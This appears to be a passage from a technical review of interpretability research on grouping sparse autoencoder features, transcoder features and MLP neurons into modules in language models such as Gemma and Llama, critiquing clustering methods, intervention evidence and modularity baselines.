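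A supernode for a state also isn't necessarily a step towards the answer. For a prompt about Wilmington, Delaware, the pipeline also produced groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey. Patel and colleagues therefore intervened on the groups for the linking state or country. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them raised it, including on prompts that the model originally got wrong. They did not report the same interventions on neighbouring places or random groups. Birardi and Paulo's results suggest that the lower probability could have a less specific cause, though such a cause is less likely to explain the increase.

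Annotating a graph costs a few cents, so one can annotate far more graphs than anyone could read. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a stronger model rate them, and looked at the top ten, of which two seemed interesting. In one, a highway leaves the city and "begins to follow the North", and the model predicts "Fork". Several river features are active although the text never mentions water, and the model went on to write about a fork of the Flathead River. They take this as a sign of planning, but it could also be a simple association between "North Fork" and rivers. Suppressing the river features would help distinguish the two explanations.

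### Groups of descriptions or parts of the computation?

Arithmetic is a good test because other work suggests what the groups should be. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes its last digit. If Gemma does something similar, supernodes for an addition prompt should include a group for each path.

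Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 additions and got 1,885 groups. A language model classified only 12 of these as naming an arithmetic mechanism. Another 1,228 named tokens in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 542 were about saying a number. Yet in a sample of 20 of the resulting graphs, the groups scored 87 per cent on feature detection and 70 per cent on text detection. They conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation.

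The descriptions are probably part of the problem. Five texts containing the digit 4 make a feature look like a detector for that digit, even if it fires only when the digits to be added are 4 and 5. Running the feature on a grid of additions could reveal this by varying the digits, much as probe prompts vary the words around a concept. Better descriptions would help with arithmetic, but they would still describe only when a feature fires.

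In their Dallas graph, for example, one feature's description mentions the word "capital" in texts about loans and markets. Its meaning belongs with economics, and the instructions say to put such unneeded senses of a word into a separate group. But its role in the computation depends on its edges. If it feeds the "say a capital city" features as strongly as the geographical "capital" features do, the rule separates features that have the same role here. Another feature fires on the names of states. Its description would fit a "Texas" group well, although it promotes "governor" rather than "Austin".

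It seems fair to treat supernodes made from descriptions as categories of labels until an intervention shows otherwise. For prompts about capitals, the categories match the steps of the computation well because each step corresponds to a concept with a common name. Addition has steps without such names, and the method finds almost nothing there. The same is probably true of other computations that people can't already describe.

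Probe prompting measures behaviour directly, but it also groups features by when they fire. Neither method compares features by their incoming and outgoing connections, even though the attribution graph contains them. Patel and colleagues list the lack of edges, layers and token positions among their pipeline's limitations. ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, does use attributions to group units.

### Two graphs over the same biology features

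If descriptions and edges can disagree, it would be useful to build both kinds of graph over the same features. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) comes close to this, but uses co-occurrence instead of descriptions.

They start from SAEs with about 65,000 features each at layers 20 and 21 of Gemma 2 2B and run the model on a biology textbook. To remove features for punctuation and general textbook language, they compare each feature's activity on this book with its activity on world history and geology textbooks. They then check examples of where each remaining feature fires and keep the features that represent a recognisable biological concept.

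In the co-occurrence graph, a feature counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds its own threshold. Winnicki and colleagues score pairs of features by Jaccard similarity, over sentences or longer units such as chapters, and keep each feature's strongest links. The transcoder graph links a layer-20 SAE feature to a layer-21 SAE feature when some transcoder feature reads from the first feature's direction and writes in the second's, and all three are active in the chosen text.

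| | Co-occurrence graph | Transcoder graph |
|---|---|---|
| Connects | Features of the same layer | Features of layer 20 to features of layer 21 |
| Basis of an edge | Presence in the same sentence, section or chapter | A path through a transcoder feature |
| Direction | None | From earlier to later |
| Scope | The whole book | One selected text |

The co-occurrence graph follows the organisation of the book. Chapters on inheritance and on the respiratory system activate different regions, and sections of the respiratory chapter have distinct but overlapping centres. Some of this is expected from the filtering, because one reason for considering a feature was that its activity was concentrated in particular chapters or sections. As with the lobes of Gemma 2 2B, topics in the text explain these regions without any assumption about components in the model.

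The transcoder graph is closer to a computation, but its edges are weaker evidence than those of an attribution graph. They show that a path exists and that the features at both ends are active, but they don't measure how much the earlier feature contributed to the later one. Winnicki and colleagues name attribution as the most important extension. The two graphs are also less independent because everything on a path must be active in the same text, so features that are never active in the same sentence can't be linked in the transcoder graph for a sentence.

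They also merge features into supernodes to make the transcoder graph readable. They first build a hierarchy of concepts over the filtered features, then take candidate groups from it. Strong active edges inside a candidate group can prevent a merger, but edges aren't used to choose the candidates. This seems backwards for finding modules, where strong internal connections are a reason to group units, but it makes more sense for a readable diagram, because merging two features hides the edge between them.

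Winnicki and colleagues don't measure how well the two graphs agree, and they don't intervene on either. One could cluster the layer-20 features twice, by co-occurrence and by which layer-21 features they feed, and compare the clusterings using adjusted mutual information. Suppressing a group from each clustering would show which kind of group has a more specific effect on the model's predictions about biology.

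## Grouping units by what drives them and what they change in the output

Unlike the two automatic methods for forming supernodes, ADAG groups units by which tokens drive them and which outputs they change. Arora and colleagues test it on MLP neurons, partly because earlier work found that neuron circuits can be as sparse as SAE feature circuits. Most of the tests use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Because the units are neurons, the results below don't show how well ADAG would work on transcoder features.

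### Two lists for each neuron

ADAG first discards neurons that barely matter on a prompt. It multiplies each neuron's activation m by the derivative of the sum of the five highest logits, and keeps the neuron if the product exceeds 0.5 per cent of that sum. For each surviving neuron, it computes two lists of numbers, which together form the neuron's attribution profile:

input attribution from token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

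output contribution to logit j = m × ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i and yⱼ is one of the five logits. The derivatives are taken with attention weights held fixed, as in attribution graphs.

Arora and colleagues argue that the evidence people use to form supernodes by hand misses influence over longer distances. They traced the activations of 128 random neurons per layer back to the input, and the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also have distant effects on the output. The first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was on a token before the one where the model made the prediction more than half the time.

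### Keeping opposite effects apart

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists, a, and of their output lists, c. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

If a is 0.9 and c is 0.6, the result is 1.08 / 1.5 = 0.72. If a is 0.9 and c is −0.8, c is set to zero, so the result is also zero. This separates neurons that have the same trigger but opposite effects, such as one that promotes "Austin" after "Dallas" and one that suppresses it. Grouping by co-activation would put these two together, and their effects would partly cancel when the group was amplified.

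An ordinary mean is less strict. Rescaling it from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] gives the nonnegative similarities that spectral clustering needs.

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean | Rescaled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The harmonic mean also separates units that have similar effects but different triggers. In the invented example about Beijing, suppose the token "China" drives the "China" feature, the token "capital" drives "capital city", and both tokens drive "say Beijing" equally. The similarity is then 0.79 between "capital city" and "say Beijing", 0.55 between "China" and "say Beijing", and 0 between "China" and "capital city". The last pair had a similarity of 0.40 when only output effects were compared.

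ADAG averages these values over the prompts on which both neurons survived the first step, and gives a similarity of 0 to pairs that never survived together. It then runs spectral clustering with a user-chosen number of clusters. The average doesn't account for the number of shared prompts, so a pair that shares one prompt can score as highly as a pair that is similar on fifty.

It also makes the measure depend on co-activation again. The prompts about state capitals are identical except for the city. A neuron that survives only on the Dallas prompt can have a nonzero similarity only with other neurons that survive there, whatever its effects. Many of the resulting clusters are labeled with a single state, and some of these might appear even if the attribution lists contained little information. Shuffling the lists among the neurons that survive on each prompt, then clustering again, would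 show how much of the grouping comes from surviving on the same prompts.

### Weakly separated groups

Arora and colleagues compared several ways of clustering the neurons from the capitals prompts. In the table, an opposing pair is two neurons in the same cluster whose contributions have opposite signs on every logit. The k-means baseline joins the two lists into one vector.

| Method | Silhouette, 16 clusters | Silhouette, 64 clusters | Opposing pairs, 16 clusters | Opposing pairs, 64 clusters |
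|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | −0.10 | 0.14 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary mean, rescaled | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| ADAG with an unnormalised Laplacian | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1.3% | 11.7% |
| k-means | −0.06 | 0.02 | 14.4% | 10.3% |

ADAG nearly eliminates opposing pairs, as its formula was designed to do. Its clusters are also far more even in size than k-means clusters. Much of that evenness comes from the normalised Laplacian, which discourages very small groups. Evenness is an advantage only if the real groups are similar in size.

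The silhouette scores are much less impressive. A neuron's silhouette compares its average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 0.07 means the neuron's own cluster is only 7 per cent closer, and 0.19 means 19 per cent closer. Tight groups that are far apart would score close to 1. These figures are averages over neurons, so some neurons are probably closer to another cluster than to their own. ADAG also has an advantage on this test, since the silhouette uses the same attribution profiles that ADAG clusters.

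A cluster can have a good label and still be poorly separated from other clusters, because the label describes the cluster's average profile. Suppose "Dallas" accounts for 60 per cent of a cluster's average input attribution. A describer would reasonably mention Dallas, but the average would be the same whether every neuron had 60 per cent or half had 90 per cent and half had 30. The neurons with 30 per cent might fit almost as well in a cluster about cities in general. As with the lobes of Gemma 2 2B, a clustering algorithm can divide a continuous range of neurons into groups that are easy to name.

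The labels are also unstable. Arora and colleagues list two sets of labels for what appear to be the same 64 clusters. Cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one set and "state tokens" in the other, and cluster 39 is "small state names" in one and "Delaware Wyoming" in the other.

### Scoring the descriptions against a person's

ADAG writes separate descriptions of what drives a cluster and what the cluster changes in the output. A second model, the simulator, predicts values from each description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Arora and colleagues tested this on eight supernodes that people had already made for the Dallas prompt, using an expert's descriptions for comparison.

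| Supernode | Input, human | Input, automatic | Output, human | Output, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The automatic descriptions match the human ones for inputs and do much better for outputs. But ADAG generated 20 candidates for each description and kept the one with the highest score, while the expert's descriptions were not selected this way. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the writer and the simulator, which may have further helped the automatic descriptions. A fairer comparison would choose the best candidate on some prompts and score it on others.

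People made these eight groups, so the scores measure how well ADAG describes a given group, but not whether its own clusters are the right ones.

### What happens when a cluster is removed

The model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent on the Dallas prompt before any intervention. Arora and colleagues then zeroed the neurons in one cluster at a time and reported the results for 25 clusters. Only three of these interventions changed the probability by more than 2.5 percentage points.

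Removing the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 per cent. On another prompt, the same removal made it answer "California" instead of "Sacramento", so the cluster seems to affect more than one state. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. ADAG found the same two steps that people had found by hand, recalling the state and then naming its capital, without being told to look for them.

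In a third prompt, the right answer was Atlanta, but the model still ranked "Georgia" first after most single-cluster removals. Only removing the cluster labelled "state name bias" put Atlanta first, which fits the label well.

The effects of other clusters match their labels less well. Removing "Los Angeles California" left Sacramento at 89.1 per cent, compared with about 93 or 94 per cent after most other removals, so the California cluster matters much less for Sacramento than the Texas cluster does for Austin. In Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, removing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" lowered Austin to 1 per cent. Arora and colleagues interpret it as a broad cluster for capitals, which would make the label too narrow.

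They don't report removing random groups of the same size. The changes from "Austin" to "Texas" and from "Sacramento" to "California" are too specific to result from general damage to the model, but smaller changes are hard to interpret without that comparison. In another experiment, on prompts that sometimes elicit harmful medical advice, changing the activity of single clusters lowered the rate of harmful answers from 28 per cent to as little as 0 or raised it to as much as 90.

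### Additions without a decisive cluster

Supernodes based on feature descriptions failed mainly on arithmetic, where Patel and colleagues found almost no groups labeled with an arithmetic mechanism. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on all 10,000 additions in their set, with 256 clusters. Among the clusters active for 18 + 24, one is active on sums near 40 or 140 and another on even sums, roles that would be hard to infer from five example texts.

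Yet removing or doubling any single cluster did not change the model's answer of 42. The lowest probability for that answer was 70.3 per cent, compared with about 92 per cent after most removals. This fits earlier research suggesting that the model adds by combining many weak rules of thumb. If so, no single cluster would be decisive, and a useful test would remove several at once.

The labels are again a poor guide to which neurons matter. Removing the neurons labelled "sums near 42" left the answer at 93.8 per cent, while removing those labelled "first operand 86" lowered it to 81.6 per cent, although neither operand is 86. Neurons can contribute to a prediction outside the range that best describes them, or they may have a second role that the average profile doesn't show.

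### Reading a feature's effect from the weights

ADAG needs prompts, and it can't directly group units that never appear on the same one. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead read a feature's effect from its weights. Normalising its decoder direction and multiplying it by the matrix that turns the model's last activation vector into logits gives one score for every token in the vocabulary:

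token scores = FinalNorm(dᵢ) W_U

The feature directly promotes the tokens with high scores. Liu and Deng similarly multiply the encoder direction by the token embeddings to find which input tokens tend to activate the feature.

Many features have no clear theme among their top tokens. Liu and Deng count a feature as having one if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few of the top 100 tokens. One feature that meets these criteria promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold". Averaged over layers, 24.0 per cent of features passed this output test in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

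These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. None of the three measures has a natural break, so Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model. Half the features in that layer therefore pass each requirement. If the requirements were independent, 12.5 per cent would pass all three, and if the same features passed each one, 50 per cent would. Moving the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers the average share in Gemma 2 2B from 50.4 to 9.9 per cent.

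The spelling requirement also makes the test narrow. A feature that promotes "Austin", "Sacramento" and "Phoenix" could easily fail, even though it would be a good candidate for a "say a capital" module. So the test doesn't show that three quarters of features have no describable effect on the output.

The pattern across layers is less sensitive to the cutoffs. In the Gemma models, the share is high in early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, almost no features pass the output test in early layers, but more than half pass it in the last layer, and the input test shows the reverse. The Gemma models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama uses separate matrices. An early Gemma feature that responds to a word can therefore look as if it promotes that word.

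### Do the predicted effects occur?

Liu and Deng removed 100 passing features per layer, each on the prompt where it fires most strongly, and measured the change in the logit of its top predicted token. For comparison, they paired each one with a feature that failed all three requirements but fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, and removed that feature too. Across 16 layers of two models, the median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the passing features and at most about 0.13 for the others. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs.

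This shows that the weights often predict which token a feature promotes. The comparison is a less convincing measure of how much the other features matter. There was no reason to expect them to affect that particular token, and matching their vector lengths doesn't equalize how strongly they fire. The prompt was the best one for the passing feature but could have been a weak one for its partner.

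Some features may have little direct effect on output tokens because they control attention. Liu and Deng identify features that change what a token attends to in the next layer or how much attention it receives. Removing these features typically altered attention at least nine times as much as removing matched features did. Grouping features only by the tokens they promote would leave out this role.

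Liu and Deng use token scores to classify single features and don't cluster them. Clustering would be straightforward, since the cosine similarity between two features' token scores can be computed without any text. It would work best in late layers, because an early feature may have most of its effect through later features. The direct projection misses these indirect effects, while ADAG's derivatives include them.

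### Grouping contexts by the features that matter

Marks and colleagues had already tried a related approach in 2024, but they clustered contexts rather than features. They used passages from The Pile where the 70-million-parameter Pythia model gave the correct next token a high probability, excluding cases where the model could copy an earlier pair of tokens.

They tried five ways of describing what happens inside the model on each context. Only one uses the effects of SAE features. It estimates how much the probability of the correct token would change if each feature were set to zero, so two contexts count as similar if the same features matter in them. For most versions, they ran spectral clustering on 8,192 contexts. They then looked for the features with the largest effects across each cluster, which gives a group of features for each kind of prediction. A feature can belong to several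 groups.

Cluster 475 contains contexts in which the next word is "to". Marks and colleagues found two mechanisms behind this apparently single behaviour. One involves features for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and the other involves features for objects that come before "to", as in "They asked us to". Another cluster, for continuing numbered sequences, combines general features for counting upwards with narrow ones that recognise a repeated pattern around a specific number. Marks and colleagues call evaluating such clusters an open problem.

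### Features that never fire together

Grouping features by effect can find relationships that co-activation can't, as the two mechanisms for "to" show. Suppose feature A fires on "excited", feature B fires on "us" after "asked", and they never fire in the same passage. The scores below are invented.

| Feature | "to" | "that" | "for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Their co-activation is zero, but the cosine similarity of their token scores is 12 / √170, or about 0.92, so grouping by promoted tokens would put them together. ADAG would give them a similarity of 0 because they share no prompt, and even on a shared prompt their different triggers would keep the similarity low.

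A and B belong in the same module if the goal is to stop the model from outputting "to", but in separate modules if the goal is to understand how it detects that "to" fits. Grouping by effect alone can also produce very broad groups for common words, since many unrelated features promote "the".

To test whether features A and B share an effect, one could remove A where it normally fires, add B's decoder direction at a matching strength, and check whether the model's predictions stay the same. If only the probability of "to" recovers while other predictions change, the features share an effect on that token but not a wider role.

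## Are feature modules cleaner than neuron clusters?

ADAG's clusters consist of neurons, while most of the other modules so far consist of features. Researchers usually prefer features because neurons mix meanings, so a cluster of neurons should mix them too. But using features requires training a dictionary, which reproduces the model only approximately. If neurons gave equally good modules, the dictionary would be unnecessary.

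### How a shared neuron blurs two groups

Suppose three features for Chinese cities all influence each other, three features for code punctuation do the same, and nothing links the two sets. The graph is two separate triangles, with a Q of 0.5. Now suppose the model uses a single neuron for one of the city features and one of the code features. The triangles then share a corner. The best division puts the shared neuron in only one of the two groups, and Q falls to 0.11. Ablating the group that contains this neuron would also damage the other group.

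Dunefsky and colleagues argue that interpretable features are typically combinations of very many neurons. If so, most neurons are shared between features, and a neuron graph should have few clean groups.

A dictionary can also make a model look tidier than it is. Olah (2025) warns in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a sparse replacement may produce the right outputs by a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. If the model uses one neuron for both jobs, the two separate triangles describe only the transcoder.

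### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

The strongest evidence against the case for features comes from the group behind ADAG. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They used a benchmark from Marks and colleagues made up of paired prompts, such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are", and "The parent", which should be followed by "is". Harder versions add a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of the four versions, they ranked units on 300 pairs and tested the ranking on another 40.

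The test keeps the highest-ranked units, which form the circuit, and sets all others to their average activation. Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the value when every unit is at its average. Completeness uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps everything else, so the ideal is 0. (The completeness score for attribution graphs is a different measure.) If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for nothing, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.4 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

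For comparison, Arora and colleagues ran the same test on features from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with eight times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. They treated neurons differently from earlier work in two ways.

The first concerns which values count as neurons. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, and switching to those of its hidden layer made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which gives those coordinates a special role, while each output coordinate is a sum over all the neurons.

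Neurons were still somewhat behind SAE features, so Arora and colleagues also changed the ranking method. They replaced integrated gradients, the ten-point method of Marks and colleagues, with relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. RelP freezes the quantities that are frozen in an attribution graph, plus part of the MLP's nonlinearity, then multiplies each neuron's change in activation by the derivative.

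RelP also needs a correction for gated MLPs, which multiply two signals. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each signal by its derivative and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP therefore halves the derivatives at each such product, so that the contributions add up to the output.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAE features. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the ranking counts a neuron separately at each token. The final tests ran on the original model, so the frozen approximation affected only the choice of neurons.

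Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and on Gemma 2 9B, with the smaller dictionary. Circuits of hidden neurons were again far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and close in size to circuits of SAE features. The larger dictionary made little difference to the size of the SAE circuits.

### A small circuit can be a single tangle

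These results suggest that neurons can be useful units for tracing a computation. They are much less informative about modules, because 200 neurons could all be connected to each other. Arora and colleagues also ranked the edges among the 1,000 most important neurons, and needed about 100,000 edges, an average of at least 200 per neuron, to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent. They didn't cluster this graph or calculate its Q.

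The comparison favours the SAEs in one respect, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a node if its attribution was high enough. This node counts as one unit, even though it is a whole vector that may carry much of what the dictionary missed. Without it, the SAE circuits might have needed more features or been less faithful. The neurons did well on this benchmark despite that disadvantage.

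The benchmark is a bigger limitation because it covers only one grammatical task, subject-verb agreement, in several sentence patterns. Agreement is very common in training text and has only two possible answers for each verb. A rare fact or a narrow concept might need many more neurons.

Arora and colleagues did look at a harder case, the Dallas prompt, in the instruction-tuned version of Llama. Their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name other states' capitals. On most of 50 similar prompts, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

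Neurons can therefore represent the same steps that people had found with transcoder features. But people chose both the neurons and the groups, and the strength of steering varied between groups. The experiment doesn't show that the neuron graph separates into six parts.

Some of the neurons for agreement also have mixed meanings. One in layer 19 is strongly negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what look like plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Treating positive and negative activations as separate units would help with this neuron, but not with one whose positive activations alone cover several topics.

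### Where features still have an advantage

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied the same question for transcoders. They counted a feature as matching a neuron if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's. In the last third of the layers, matching features made up at least 40% of attribution graph nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers, they made up at most a third.

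In late layers, a module of features and a cluster of neurons may contain many of the same units. Their co-activation graphs can still differ, because a feature fires less often than the neuron it matches. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical matching feature fired about a third as often. The neuron graph would therefore include many weaker firings that the feature graph leaves out.

Neurons mix meanings most in their weaker activations. In tests of how easily one could tell different units' examples apart, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples covered the full range.

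Features also did much better on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and found the feature and the neuron that best detected each one. The feature's strongest example contained the phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. The neurons still scored well as detectors, so a good detection score doesn't show that a unit specifically represents the phrase.

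When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also has unrelated meanings. The transcoder combines a few neurons into features that respond only to red. A module for colours would be much easier to recognise from those features than from the neurons. It's less clear whether the model itself uses "red" as a unit at that point, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far such features reflect the original model.

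They also replaced the MLP with only its most active neurons and a trained linear correction. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. The case for feature modules therefore seems strongest for narrow concepts and early layers, and fairly weak for broad behaviours in late layers.

### Neuron communities from ten million prompts

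These studies compare individual units or small circuits. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, clustered neurons directly and tested the groups on new text. Their method, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, has four steps:

1. On each of ten million prompts, multiply each neuron's activation at the last token by the derivative of the log probability of the model's top prediction. Keep the five neurons in each layer with the largest absolute values.
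2. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Run Leiden at six settings that produce groups of different sizes, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. On another ten million prompts, test whether each group is necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

The graph reflects something closer to shared importance than to plain co-activation, since a neuron enters the list only if it affects the prediction. The clustering objective also differs from Q, because it rewards edge weight inside a group and subtracts a fixed penalty for every pair of members. Raising the penalty gives smaller groups. The edge weights provide the correction for chance.

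The sufficiency test is unusually close to a causal test of separation. It removes every MLP neuron in the tested layers except the group itself and a few neurons that matter on a large share of prompts, and the prediction must stay nearly the same. Removing only the group must change the prediction substantially, and so must removing every neuron in those layers except those few. Without this last condition, any group would pass in layers that don't affect the prediction.

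One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". When Shilov and colleagues removed these neurons on the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only these six and four of the always-important neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median KL divergence of 0.053.

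The members of one group are partly interchangeable, and removing any one of them barely changes the prediction. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Some communities may therefore consist of one important neuron and several less important ones.

On 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, at least one group passed all the tests in at least one layer. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the same group had to pass over at least four layers, and to 3.3 per cent when it had to pass over at least twelve. Even a group that passes accounts only for what the tested layers contribute, since the rest of the model stays intact.

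Some of this coverage is due to chance, because many groups and sets of layers could pass on each prompt. Shilov and colleagues measured this by swapping neurons between groups within each layer, which preserves the size of each group and how often each neuron appears. In a smaller run, the real groups covered 9.9 per cent of prompts, compared with 2.9 per cent for the shuffled groups. This is good evidence that it matters which neurons are grouped together.

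Most of the groups perform simple tasks. A language model classified 42.3 per cent of those found at one setting as completing common phrases, 19.5 per cent as suppressing particular words, and only 3.7 per cent as involving retrieval or computation. The method also analyses only the last token, so it would miss a group that responds to "Dallas" at one position and contributes to "Austin" at another.

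Shilov and colleagues show that neurons can form reusable groups without a dictionary. They didn't run the same procedure on features, which might cover more than 10.3 per cent of prompts, or cover the same prompts with smaller groups.

### Communities that exist before training

Work on clustering neurons predates work on feature modules. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* found that the weights of trained networks divide into groups more easily than those of untrained networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work by Lange and colleagues that scored modularity on graphs built from neurons' activations or gradients.

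In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) instead clustered the coordinates of the activation vector that passes between layers. They recorded this vector at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They then correlated every pair of coordinates, kept the 20 strongest links for each coordinate, and ran Leiden separately at each layer, which gave between 6 and 87 communities per layer.

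They then tested whether these communities match the structure of a layer's Jacobian. For each pair of communities, one before the layer and one after it, they replaced all the Jacobian entries linking the two with the average of those entries. If the communities describe how the layer works, the averaged matrix should retain more of the original than one made the same way from random groups of the same sizes.

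The communities matched the Jacobian better than random groups did, but the effect was strongest in a model with random weights. In an OLMo checkpoint from before training, the communities matched better in all 32 layers. One possible reason is that an untrained layer passes most of its input on unchanged. Coordinates that stay grouped from one layer to the next would then match the Jacobian better than random groups, even though the layer has learned nothing.

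Training did change which coordinates the Jacobian amplified in OLMo. After training, it amplified coordinates with links to several communities more than those with links mainly within one in 24 of the 32 layers, compared with none before. The typical difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and in many layers of Gemma it went the other way. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that studies of activation graphs include an untrained model wherever possible.

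These communities would also be a weak baseline for features. Each coordinate sums the outputs of many neurons and attention heads, so the coordinates resemble the MLP outputs that made neurons look so bad in earlier comparisons.

### How much Q can chance produce?

No published study appears to have calculated Q for a neuron graph and a feature graph of the same model. ADAG's neuron clusters have low silhouette scores, but there are no feature clusters to compare them with, so the scores don't show whether feature clusters are cleaner.

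Even if both scores existed, they could easily mislead, because the two graphs could differ in density. McDiarmid and Skerman's rule for random graphs is one over the square root of the average number of edges per node. Taken literally, it gives the following approximate values.

| Average edges per node | Best Q of a random graph |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
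| 200 | 0.07 |

The graph of GPT-2's attention heads in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* has 133 connected heads and 717 links, or about 11 per head. Its Q of 0.283 is close to what the rule gives for a random graph of that density. The link weights and the uneven number of links per head would change that baseline somewhat, but the score alone is little evidence of modules. The membership of the groups is more informative, since five heads known to continue repeated patterns fell in the same group in every run.

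Suppose a researcher finds a Q of 0.60 for a feature graph with 4 edges per node, and 0.45 for a neuron graph with 25. The feature graph has the higher Q, but it exceeds its random value by only 0.10, while the neuron graph exceeds its own by 0.25. Pruning alone could produce this reversal, because a stricter threshold leaves fewer edges, which raises the Q expected at random.

### Designing a fair comparison

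A fair comparison would start with the same model, prompts and layers, and the same number of active units per token. For neurons, this means keeping only the strongest activations and treating positive and negative ones as separate units. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 per layer.

The neuron graph and the feature graph should use the same definition of an edge. A neuron, like a transcoder feature, reads from some directions and writes to another, so RelP can estimate the direct effect of one unit on another in both graphs, and the researcher can treat the direction and sign of edges the same way. If the neuron graph used co-activation and the feature graph used attribution, a difference between their modules could come from the units or from the edge definition.

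The graphs should also have the same number of nodes and edges. Keeping a fixed number of the strongest edges is better than using a fixed threshold, because neurons and features have different scales. Since any one size could favour one kind of unit, the researcher should repeat the comparison at several sizes and report how much of the model's output each graph accounts for. Merging near-copies of a feature in successive layers would also help, because they could otherwise form tidy groups that contain only one concept.

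Each graph then needs its own random controls. A common method is to pick two edges, A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B. Repeating this many times scrambles the groups while leaving every node with the same number of edges. For weighted graphs, the controls should also preserve the total weight at each node as closely as possible. The researcher should run the same clustering algorithm on the real and scrambled graphs, with several random seeds, and compare both the scores and the stability of the groups. Comparing stability helps catch cases like the ring of features, which had a Q of 0.5 but no natural place to cut it.

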